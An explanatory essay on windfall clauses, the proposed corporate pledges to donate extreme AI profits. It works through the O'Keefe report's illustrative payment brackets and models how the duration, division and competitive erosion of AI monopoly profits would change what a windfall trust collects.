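# Windfall clauses and how long AI monopoly profits would last

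## What a windfall clause is, and what monopoly profit means

A windfall clause is a binding promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. The company makes the promise while it still looks unlikely to have to pay. Profits are measured against gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of all countries, and in the best-known proposal the heavy obligations begin when profits reach 1% of GWP. If GWP were $100 trillion, that would mean a profit of $1 trillion in one year. The money would go to a windfall trust, a body that invests it or distributes it for the public good.

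The amount a trust would collect depends on the wording of the promise, how large the profits get, how many companies share them, and how long they last before competition pushes prices down towards the cost of supply. A company can earn profits on this scale only while its customers have no equally good supplier.

### From Bostrom's book to a draft contract

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. The EA Forum wiki entry *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to a single page of the book. Bostrom wanted AI developers to adopt an early norm, which he called the common good principle, that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. They could adopt it without a treaty and without giving up their commercial motives. A company could honour the principle through a windfall clause, under which its shareholders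 would keep all profit up to some very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everyone alive would share the rest equally. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because any given company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling, but that humanity would hold a valuable guarantee if many companies made it.

Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this passage into the outline of a contract. They published it first as a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), and then as a full report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI address for correspondence.

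The contract is between a signatory and a distributor. The signatory is a firm that builds or uses AI systems capable of earning a windfall, or is trying to. O'Keefe and colleagues say nations and universities could also sign, but they write mainly about private corporations because these lead the field. The distributor receives the money and, as a party to the contract, has a legal right to it. O'Keefe and colleagues describe several possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to make grants to highly cost-effective projects, while an AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary, and could pay the money out at once or invest it for people not yet born.

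In return the company gets goodwill from customers and staff, and perhaps some protection from governments that might otherwise seize its assets. One precedent is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and began to fear criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

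### How much a signatory would owe

The windfall function sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give one as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. Their example works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band.

| Year's profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit within the band | Total owed at the top of the band | Total as a share of all profit |
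|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP | about 18% |
| above 10% | 50% | – | – |

In the report's example, a company's profit equals 2% of GWP. The company owes nothing on the first 0.1%. It owes 1% of the next 0.9%, which is 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of the remaining 1%, which is 0.2%. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of the company's profit. If *p* is the year's profit as a percentage of GWP, and *p* is between 1 and 10, the company owes 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1) percent of GWP.

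In a $100 trillion economy, the company in the example would earn $2 trillion and pay $209 billion. Under Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling, the same company would have paid $1 trillion. It would keep none of its profit above that ceiling and so would have no reason to earn more. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to be better off with more profit, and their function leaves them at least half of every additional dollar. They also wanted the amount owed to rise without jumps, because a company that suddenly owed a large sum on crossing a threshold would have a strong motive to spend wastefully or shift profits to stay just below it.

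The 1% band is meant mainly to establish a habit of paying, since its rate roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. A signatory that has paid small sums for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate, so a company in that band would in effect pay a second tax.

Profit here means income before income taxes, added up across a signatory and its subsidiaries. The clause compares profit with GWP because AI might itself make the world economy much larger, which would make a trillion dollars less remarkable. O'Keefe made the same point in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. On 2018 figures, the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose estimated profits reached even the band with a 1% rate.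 Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of GWP and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of GWP.

### Why the promise has to come early

In their conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues call for a clause to be in force before any AI firm has "a serious prospect" of such profits, mainly because a promise to pay an enormous sum in an improbable future is cheap today. They also calculate how much the promise would cost.

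They imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Under the function, the company would owe $488 billion a year. For simplicity, they suppose it then owes this sum every year forever, and they discount the future at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. If the windfall were certain, the promise would cost $64.9 billion in present value. With a 1% chance, it costs $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away that year.

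The method somewhat understates the cost because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual practice is to divide by 1.1, which would give about $1.08 billion. The assumption that the windfall never ends raises the estimate by much more. If the profits lasted a single year, both the cost to the company and the value to the public would be about a tenth as large.

Company law is another reason to sign early. Directors must act in the corporation's interest, and a donation of several hundred billion dollars would be hard to defend on the day it was paid. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts in Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated, should judge the promise by what it was worth when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options Facebook issued to Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the whole company at $100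 million. Those options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be an absurd amount to pay for one year's work, but nobody in 2005 could have known how much the options would be worth.

Once a company expects a windfall, the promise becomes expensive and its directors have good grounds to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the companies most willing to sign will therefore probably be those with a low chance of earning a windfall soon, and they call the project time-sensitive. A trust would do best if all the leading companies signed before any of them knew which would win.

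### Marginal cost, quasi-rent and monopoly rent

AI companies can charge far more than it costs to run their models and still make no unusual profit. Suppose a company spends $10 billion to train a model, which then costs one cent per answer to run. The cent is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The $10 billion is a sunk cost, because the company has already spent it, however many answers it sells.

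Suppose also that the company will sell 200 billion answers before the model is out of date, and that its investors could have earned 10% elsewhere over the same period. To match that return, the company has to take in $11 billion on top of its running costs, or 5.5 cents per answer. Running the model adds one cent per answer, so the lowest price at which the venture makes sense is 6.5 cents.

At 6.5 cents the company earns no monopoly rent, even though it charges six and a half times its marginal cost and its 85% margin after running costs might well look like a sign of monopoly. The $11 billion is a quasi-rent, income above running costs that only repays money already sunk (here with the ordinary return on it). Monopoly rent is profit beyond what it takes to keep capital and effort in the business, which a company earns because rivals cannot match its offer.

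Now suppose no rival has a comparable model, and the company can charge 20 cents an answer and still sell 200 billion answers. It takes in $38 billion above its running costs. Of this, $11 billion is quasi-rent, as before, and $27 billion is monopoly rent.

Real cases are harder to judge because investors also have to be paid for risk. If half of all such training runs failed to produce a model that anyone wanted, a successful one would have to bring in $22 billion to make up for the failures, and the break-even price would be 12 cents. A company charging 12 cents would look extraordinarily profitable next to its failed competitors, but investors in the industry as a whole would earn an ordinary return.

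Competition affects the two kinds of income differently. If newcomers can train an equally good model for $10 billion and expect to win enough customers, a price of 20 cents will attract them, and the monopoly rent will shrink. Quasi-rent is at risk when two companies have already trained equally good models, because both gain from any sale at more than a cent. If they compete hard enough for customers, the price can fall below 6.5 cents, and neither will recover what it spent on training.

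The clause does not distinguish between the two kinds of income, because it applies to a single year's accounting profit. If training grew much larger, a company might spend $1 trillion on it in one year, book the whole sum as a cost at once, and take in $1.1 trillion above running costs the next year. Over the two years it would have earned an ordinary 10%. In a $100 trillion economy, however, the second year's profit would be 1.1% of GWP, and under the illustrative function the company would owe $29 billion, more than a quarter of its $100 billion gain over the two years. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the accounting rules need more work, especially to avoid punishing companies for reinvesting.

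### The premise of a few dominant companies

The training bill also helps explain why only a few companies might end up supplying AI. In the example above, a company with 200 billion sales breaks even at 6.5 cents, while a rival with the same training bill and only 20 billion sales breaks even at 56 cents. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and still make money. An industry whose costs favour a handful of suppliers like this is called a natural oligopoly, or a natural monopoly if they favour only one.

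O'Keefe and colleagues start from the premise that AI could have features of a natural global oligopoly. They cite economies of scale and the generality of machine learning. If what a system learns in one field carries over to others, a company that works in many fields has an advantage over a specialist. They treat the premise as tentative. Skills might not transfer well, in which case AI could produce many separate monopolies, one per industry. Better algorithms might need less data, or privacy law might limit how much data a company can collect. They write that economists are far from consensus on how concentrated the industry will become. On duration, they say only that the owners of AI firms could hold outsized power for a long time if a stable monopoly or oligopoly emerges.

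A market with few companies does not necessarily produce very large profits, since a handful of suppliers can still compete hard on price. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and author whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite in support of the premise, expects AI industries to tend towards monopoly while prices fall. How profits are divided among signatories also matters, because the clause's brackets apply higher rates to larger profits. Two signatories with profits of 1% of GWP each would together owe 0.018% of GWP, less than a tenth of what one signatory with 2% would owe.

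Even a clause that pays out in full would repair only part of the damage from monopoly pricing. If an answer costs one cent to supply but sells for 20 cents, someone willing to pay 10 cents goes without. Economists call this a deadweight loss, and no donation makes up for it. A clause can give some of what customers overpaid back to the public, though not necessarily to the same customers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the rest to antitrust law, but note that American law does not forbid a monopoly won without anticompetitive conduct.

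O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection that no company will ever earn enough to owe a serious sum. They say the clause is meant for an unlikely case, which AI could be transformative enough to make possible. Other policies would have to deal with futures in which profits stay smaller. O'Keefe and colleagues call their thresholds a first attempt and say a revised function could make payment neither too likely nor too unlikely. They also think the clause would bring some benefits without any payment, such as a stronger norm that AI should serve everyone.

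This is a reasonable defence of having some clause, since people insure against fires they do not expect. It is a much weaker defence of the illustrative thresholds. A company that earned $900 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy would be more profitable than any company in history, and it would owe $8 billion. Most of what a trust could collect would come from profits above the 1% threshold, so the objection depends on whether profits can reach that threshold and stay there.

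### Signatures so far, and the Windfall Trust today

No major AI company had signed a windfall clause by the start of 2025. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) resolved to "no" that February, after forecasters had put the chance at 1%. No signature has come to light since. The question page, by a user called AABoyles (2020), also lists a 1% chance that a clause will have been activated five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly whatever people can. That forecast is weak evidence about profits, because a clause that nobody signs cannot be activated, however rich the companies become.

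AI companies and their affiliates have instead announced other kinds of gifts. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. The stake would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation investors were considering before the company's stock market debut, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March to grant $1 billion over the following year, Fortune (2026) reported. Neither gift depends on profits passing a threshold. The Anthropic fund's shares would have value even if the company never earned a windfall, and the foundation's pledge is a fixed sum regardless of OpenAI's growth.

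The organisation now called the Windfall Trust began as a project to design a fund like the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, but it is not itself that fund. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and be seeded with money from windfall clauses. The fund would aim to provide an income for everyone, starting with the poorest. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

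Since then the Trust has moved towards policy work. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast episode with its founder and chief executive, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and societies prepare for the economic effects of AI. The Trust publishes a newsletter and a policy atlas for officials seeking responses to economic disruption. In July 2026 it held a workshop in Washington with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition. According to the Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people from AI labs, trade unions, civil society and international bodies worked through two scenarios for the economy. The following month the Trust won one of 14 grants from OpenAI. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the Trust will use the grant to expand working groups on tax, jobs, welfare and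 competitiveness in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and to start an international one.

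## How the length of the monopoly changes what a trust collects

The windfall function applies to each year's profit separately, so the total a trust would collect over a monopoly's life is the sum of what the company owes each year. Estimating that total requires an assumption about how profit changes from year to year.

### A simple model of fading profits

The simplest assumption is that competition removes the same fraction of a company's profit every year. The persistence rate, *r*, is the share of this year's excess profit that remains next year, so at a rate of 0.8 a fifth disappears annually. If first-year profit is *P*, then

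profit in year *t* = *P* × *r*^*t*

where *t* is 0 in the first year, 1 in the second, and so on. The half-life, the time it takes profit to fall by half, is the value of *t* at which *r*^*t* equals 0.5. Taking logarithms gives

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln *r*

This comes to 1 year at a persistence rate of 0.5, 3.1 years at 0.8 and 6.6 years at 0.9. These rates are illustrative, but economists have measured actual rates in many industries.

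The model treats all of the company's profit as excess profit, which eventually fades to nothing. A real company would more likely settle at an ordinary level of profit, but this would hardly change what the trust collects. A company that settled at a profit of $300 billion a year would owe the trust $1.8 billion a year.

$120 trillion is a convenient round figure for the size of the world economy. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. The World Bank, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest as a possible official source for gross world product, has almost the same figure for 2025, $118.4 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)*. The IMF has since raised its 2026 projection to about $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion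 Global Economy* (2026).

Suppose a company earns $2.4 trillion in its first year, or 2% of a GWP of $120 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the $1.2 trillion above the 1% threshold ($240 billion). The total is $250.8 billion. If GWP were $128 trillion, the total would be $235.5 billion, so using the round number makes only a small difference.

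The table follows this company at two persistence rates, with GWP held at $120 trillion and all amounts in billions of dollars.

| *t* | Profit at 0.5 | Owed at 0.5 | Profit at 0.8 | Owed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 250.8 | 2,400 | 250.8 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 10.8 | 1,920 | 154.8 |
| 2 | 600 | 4.8 | 1,536 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 300 | 1.8 | 1,229 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 150 | 0.3 | 983 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 75 | 0 | 786 | 6.7 |
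| 6 and later | 75 | 0 | 3,146 | 16.6 |
| Total | 4,800 | 269 | 12,000 | 532 |

If profit instead stayed at $2.4 trillion for 20 years and then fell to zero, the trust would collect $5.0 trillion. None of these totals discounts later payments.

### Why payments fall faster than profit

At a persistence rate of 0.5, the company's profit halves between the first year and the second, and its payment falls by 96%. At 0.8, the profit falls by a fifth and the payment by 38%. The payment falls faster than the profit because the first dollars lost are those above the 1% threshold, on which the company was paying 20 cents each. It pays a cent or nothing on each of the dollars that last longest.

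Nearly all of the money therefore comes from the years in which profit is above 1% of GWP. The number of years before profit falls to the threshold is

ln(threshold / *P*) / ln *r*

In the example, first-year profit is exactly twice the threshold, so this time is one half-life. At a rate of 0.8, the company makes four annual payments in the 20% band, the last on only $29 billion of profit. Those four payments make up $500 billion of the $532 billion total. The remaining years add $32 billion, although the company earns $4.9 trillion in them.

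Lasting profits are worth much more to a trust because of the same arithmetic. A company that earns $2.4 trillion a year for twenty years makes four times the profit it would at a persistence rate of 0.8, but it donates more than nine times as much. It gives away about 10% of its total profit in the first case and 4% in the second.

A longer monopoly helps the trust only if annual profits are high enough. A company that earned exactly 1% of GWP every year for 20 years would make $24 trillion and owe $216 billion, which is less than the company in the example owes for its first year alone. A high peak can also bring the trust more than a long decline. If first-year profit were $4.8 trillion and halved every year, the company would earn $9.6 trillion in all and owe almost exactly $1 trillion, nearly twice what the trust gets from the $12 trillion earned at a rate of 0.8.

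The model starts at peak profit, but real profits would have to climb to it. O'Keefe and colleagues think a signatory is unlikely to jump quickly from owing nothing to paying the 20% rate. But if profit doubled each year from $150 billion to $2.4 trillion, then halved each year, the years before the peak would add only $17.7 billion to the $269 billion.

Because the function applies to each year's profits separately, the amount owed also depends on when a company books its profits. A company that earned $4.8 trillion in four equal years would owe $43 billion, but it would owe $269 billion if it earned the same total with profits that halved every year. A signatory with some freedom over when it books its income would have good reason to spread it out.

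One worry about the clause is that a signatory might sell its AI business to a company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit, so the trust would receive at least as much as if the signatory had kept the business. In the model, it would receive far more. Profits that start at $2.4 trillion and persist at 0.8 are worth $8.8 trillion to a buyer who discounts at 10%. A signatory that sold for that price, and earned nothing else that year, would owe $1.5 trillion. If it kept the business, its payments would have a present value of $486 billion. The sale raises more because it counts many years of profit in a single year, which puts most of the price in the 20% band.

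### Sharing the profit among several companies

Competition can reduce a trust's income even if the industry's total profits stay the same. Suppose three signatories earn $0.8 trillion each, which adds up to the single company's $2.4 trillion. Each owes 1% of the $680 billion it earns above the lowest threshold, or $6.8 billion. The trust collects $20.4 billion in total, compared with $250.8 billion from the single company.

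This loss of 92% is almost as large as the loss from halving the monopolist's profit, and it does not shrink over time. Three companies that each kept earning $0.8 trillion a year for 20 years would earn $48 trillion in total and owe $408 billion. A single company whose profits started at $2.4 trillion and shrank by a fifth every year would earn a quarter as much in total but owe more, $532 billion. To owe as much in one year as the monopolist does, three equal companies would have to earn about $1.56 trillion each, or 3.9% of GWP between them.

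The trust collects more when profits are split unequally. If one company earned $1.6 trillion and two others earned $0.4 trillion each, the leader would owe $90.8 billion and the others $2.8 billion each, for a total of $96.4 billion. That assumes all three have signed. If the leader had not signed, the trust would receive $5.6 billion.

The same gap gives a monopolist a strong reason to look like several companies. If each subsidiary had its own brackets, the company in the example could divide its profit equally among three of them and save $230 billion a year. The clause prevents this by combining the profits of subsidiaries, but it would not combine those of companies with different owners. If an antitrust court broke the monopolist into three independent companies, payments would fall by 92% even if their combined profit stayed the same. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a break-up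 would make the clause less necessary. Customers would gain directly if the new companies competed on price, but if they did not compete much, the public would lose most of the donations and get little in return.

This result is in some tension with the purpose of the clause. In their conference paper, O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profit that a company could earn only through AI breakthroughs that transform the economy. If three companies each made $0.8 trillion from such breakthroughs, their profits would clearly meet that definition, but none of the companies would reach the band with serious obligations under the illustrative function.

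### A growing world economy

So far GWP has stayed at $120 trillion, but the thresholds rise with it. The IMF projections imply growth of about 4.6% a year between 2026 and 2031. That figure is in current dollars, so it includes inflation. What counts for the brackets is profit as a share of GWP, and if GWP grows at a rate *g*, that share changes each year by a factor of

*r* / (1 + *g*)

With a persistence rate of 0.8 and gross world product (GWP) growing 4.6% a year, the company's profit as a share of GWP is multiplied by 0.76 each year. That share halves every 2.6 years, faster than the dollar profit, which halves every 3.1 years.

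The next table gives the total a trust would collect if first-year profit were $2.4 trillion and GWP started at $120 trillion.

| Path of the company's profit | Half-life | Total with GWP fixed | Total with GWP growing 4.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence rate 0.5 | 1.0 years | $269 billion | $268 billion |
| Persistence rate 0.8 | 3.1 years | $532 billion | $490 billion |
| Persistence rate 0.9 | 6.6 years | $977 billion | $790 billion |
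| $2.4 trillion a year for 20 years | none | $5.0 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

Growth in the world economy hardly affects what the trust collects from a short windfall, because the company makes its large payment before the thresholds have risen much, but it halves what the trust collects from the longest one. After 16 years the 1% threshold has passed $2.4 trillion, and the company drops out of the 20% band even though its dollar profit hasn't fallen. To keep paying at the original rate, it would have to keep its profit at the same share of GWP, which is harder than keeping the same dollar profit. A company that kept its profit at 2% of GWP for 20 years would owe about $8.0 trillion in total.

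AI could also make the economy grow much faster than the IMF expects. If GWP grew by 20% a year, a company with a steady annual profit of $2.4 trillion would owe $250.8 billion in the first year and $21.5 billion in the fifth. O'Keefe and colleagues tied the brackets to GWP with such growth in mind. This is still inconvenient for a trust, because very large profits are most likely if AI transforms the economy, and the thresholds would probably rise fastest then too.

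### What the promise costs if the windfall ends

The assumption about duration also drives O'Keefe and colleagues' estimate of what it would cost a company to sign. Their imaginary signatory owes $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards, and they calculate the present value in 2019 as follows:

$488.12 billion × (0.9^41 + 0.9^42 + 0.9^43 + …) = $64.9 billion

O'Keefe and colleagues assumed constant payments because actual payments would depend on how the company's profits grew relative to gross world product, which they considered too speculative to estimate. They hoped others would improve on their figure.

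A first improvement is to assume that the payments eventually stop. Under the same method, a windfall that lasts *n* years has a present value of $64.9 billion × (1 − 0.9^*n*). This gives $26.6 billion for five years, $42.3 billion for ten and $57.0 billion for twenty. Half the value of the endless windfall comes from its first six and a half years, because the discount rate is so high that later payments have little present value.

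If the profits fade instead of stopping suddenly, the cost is lower still. Suppose GWP stays at $268 trillion after 2060 and the company's profit falls by a fifth each year from its initial $5 trillion. The company owes $488 billion in the first year, $288 billion in the second, $128 billion in the third and $23 billion in the fourth, when its profit is below the 1% threshold. All its payments have a present value of $12.0 billion. If profit instead halves each year (a persistence rate of 0.5), the present value is $6.9 billion, about a tenth of the original estimate.

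With the usual discounting, which divides by 1.1 for each year of delay, an endless windfall is worth about $108 billion, a ten-year one $66 billion and a five-year one $41 billion. The original estimate of $64.9 billion used a harsher discount, which lowered it, and assumed the windfall was permanent, which raised it. If the windfall lasts ten years, these two effects almost cancel out. If it lasts five, the assumption of permanence has the larger effect, so the original estimate is well above the corrected $41 billion.

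A short windfall makes the clause easier to sign because a board could more easily defend the lower expected cost. At a 1% chance of success, O'Keefe and colleagues' method puts that cost at $266 million for a five-year windfall and $649 million for an endless one. The whole difference is money that the public would not receive.

If the public is more patient than shareholders, it also loses more from a short monopoly than they save. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that many of the clause's benefits should carry a lower discount rate than its costs to shareholders. A lasting concentration of wealth and power, for instance, could do about as much harm to the distant future whether it began in 2060 or 2070. If the public discounts money at 2% a year, five years of payments starting in 2060 are worth only 9% as much to it as endless payments starting that year. For shareholders, who discount by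 the report's method, the five years of payments cost 41% as much as the endless ones.

### How much would be enough

O'Keefe and colleagues list "adequacy" among the properties a windfall function should have, meaning that payments should be in proportion to the problems the clause is meant to address. They call the $488 billion in their example "a substantial amount of money". Whether smaller or briefer payments would be adequate depends on what the trust is trying to do with them.

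Paying everyone in the world an equal amount is the most demanding use of the trust's money. The world has 8.2 billion people, according to World Report Now's *GDP, current US$*, so $250.8 billion is about $31 each. If profits halved every year, the second year's payment would be $1.32 each. The trust could instead invest what it received and pay out 4% of the fund each year, a common rule for endowments. A fund of $269 billion would provide $1.31 per person per year, and one of $532 billion would provide $2.60. Even the $5.0 trillion from a 20-year monopoly would provide about $24 a year. None of the persistence rates in these examples would fund anything close to a basic income for the world.

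Each payment would be much larger if the trust could choose its beneficiaries. The first year's $250.8 billion would give the poorest tenth of humanity about $306 each. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash grants. They expected that cash payments alone would do less good than the best use of the money. A single large payment could still be valuable to a grant-making fund, which could invest the money and spend it over decades. A fund of $269 billion would be about a quarter of the size that Norway's sovereign wealth fund was when the 2020 report came out, though Norway's fund serves fewer than six million people.

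A short windfall is harder to use for one of the clause's main stated purposes, supporting people who lose their work to AI and cannot find more. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this support to "unemployability insurance". If 100 million people were in that position, the first year's payment would give them $2,508 each. If profits persisted at 0.8, the next four payments would be worth $1,548, $780, $166 and $86 each. If profits halved every year, the second payment would fall to $108. Saving the money would smooth the payments but not make them large. At a 4% payout, the $532 billion fund would provide $213 per worker per year. The fall in AI profits would not by itself bring the jobs back, since cheaper AI would give employers even more reason to use it.

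## The view that competition soon removes the profits

Several economists and AI researchers expect unusually high profits from selling AI models to be short-lived, because customers will soon be able to buy an equally good product from a competitor. Narayanan and Kapur (2026) make the argument in most detail in *Up the Stack*. They expect AI to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but doubt that the companies selling access to models can keep much of the value AI creates. They base this doubt on a nineteenth-century model of price competition.

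### How two sellers compete the profit away

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this model of price competition in 1883. Suppose two companies sell AI models that do the same tasks equally well. Each pays $2 in running costs per task and could serve the whole market alone. Customers buy 100 billion tasks a year and always choose the cheaper seller.

If both companies charge $6, they split the market, and each earns $4 per task on 50 billion tasks, or $200 billion a year. If one cuts its price to $5.99, it wins every customer and earns $399 billion. The other now earns nothing, so it cuts to $5.98. The cuts continue until the price is almost $2, the marginal cost. The price stays there because a company that charged less than $2 would lose money on every task, and one that raised its price would lose all its customers.

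Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because in this model the second company removes all the profits at once, whereas one might expect them to shrink gradually as more companies enter. In effect, the persistence rate drops to zero when an equal rival arrives. The quasi-rent that should have repaid the cost of training disappears too.

### How well AI models fit the theory

Most real sellers avoid the paradox because their products differ or their customers cannot easily switch. Narayanan and Kapur argue that inference (running a trained model to answer requests) fits the paradox's conditions unusually well.

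People who expect competition to soon remove the profits begin with how similar the leading models are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see how small the gaps are. For a growing share of uses, customers do not need the best model. The companies' costs are also similar, since new training methods spread quickly and models of the same quality cost about the same to run.

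AI companies also have no local markets to protect them. A railway could be the only line into a town, but a data centre can serve customers far away. Sellers can change prices whenever they like. Narayanan and Kapur think collusion would fail because cheaper models just behind the frontier would take the colluding companies' customers. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026. Without the cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the price than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

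The last condition is that customers can switch providers easily. Narayanan and Kapur point to software that sends requests to any provider through the same interface. The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, agree that a customer can switch by changing a setting. They add that open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge. But that limit is loose, because when they wrote, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure usage), more than twenty times the $1.15 charged for the most used Chinese model.

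Usage data support only part of this case. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The top model on OpenRouter usually held its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. But open-weight models handled less than 30% of the tokens, even though they were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. In a given month, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their usage.

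Customers who pay ten times as much for a model with a similar benchmark score must be getting something the benchmarks don't measure, or must find it expensive to leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) points to reliability, connections with other software and the cost of migration. Large savings can still persuade a customer to move. The same paper reports that the startup Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Frank Nagle, who studies open-source AI, told MIT Sloan that companies build whole systems around one model, so switching costs them money in the short run even if it saves money later. Low switching costs therefore look like the weakest of the five conditions. Narayanan and Kapur themselves expect AI companies to escape the price war by selling products that customers find hard to leave.

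Bertrand's model also assumes each company can serve everyone. If each could handle only 60 billion of the 100 billion tasks, the more expensive seller would still get the 40 billion its rival couldn't handle, and the price would stay above $2. Narayanan and Kapur think the current shortage of computing power will pass, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect chip production to remain a bottleneck. They say the resulting profits go to Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and memory-chip makers. A windfall clause signed only by AI developers would collect nothing from those companies.

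### What a temporary leader can charge

A company with a better model can charge more than its running cost until a rival catches up. Suppose each company pays $2 to run a task, but the leader's result is worth $3 more to customers. The rival can't charge less than $2 without losing money, so customers will pay the leader up to $5. The leader charges just under $5 and makes a profit of about $3 per task. Once the rival matches its model, the price falls to $2.

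The total monopoly rent from the lead is

extra value per task × tasks per year × length of the lead in years

With 100 billion tasks a year and a six-month lead, the leader would earn $3 × 100 billion × 0.5, or $150 billion. If the rival caught up in three months, the leader would earn half as much.

The price the leader can charge depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, and hardly at all on how valuable the task is. If a customer valued the leader's result at $53 and the rival's at $50, and the rival charged $2, the leader could charge no more than $5, leaving the customer with $48 of value. AI could therefore create enormous value while its makers earned relatively little.

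A cost advantage works the same way. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) proposes a marketplace that estimates the quality of each provider's answers and increasingly sends queries to the lowest-cost provider that meets a quality standard. That provider's average profit per query approaches the gap between its own cost and the second-lowest. If its cost is one cent per query and the second-lowest is four cents, it would earn about three cents per query.

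Six months is a plausible lead over open-weight models. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. In the example, a four-month lead would earn $100 billion and a seven-month lead would earn $175 billion.

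These sums are large for a company but small for a windfall clause. If GWP were $120 trillion and the leader booked the whole $150 billion in one year and earned nothing else, it would owe 1% of the $30 billion above the lowest threshold, or $300 million. Training costs would reduce the payment. For a six-month lead to bring in 1% of GWP at $3 a task, customers would have to buy at a rate of 800 billion tasks a year.

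The example assumes that the leader stops improving while its rival catches up. A leader that kept improving could stay six months ahead for years. It would earn $300 billion a year for as long as six months of progress was worth $3 a task, so a short catch-up time does not by itself mean that the profits end quickly.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo reply that staying ahead would use up the money. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a company that spent $50 billion on training this year would spend $288 billion two years later, nearly all of its $300 billion. They compare this to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI put its revenue from the scanner into staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980. But training costs may not keep growing this fast, and a company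 that could slow its spending without losing its lead would keep the money it saved.

### Why rivals would pay to catch up

Bertrand's result is a problem for the view that rivals will keep arriving. A company thinking of spending $10 billion to match the leader can foresee that the price will fall to $2 as soon as it succeeds. It would never get its money back, so it has no reason to start. If every potential rival reasoned this way, none would enter, and the threat of a price war would protect the leader's monopoly.

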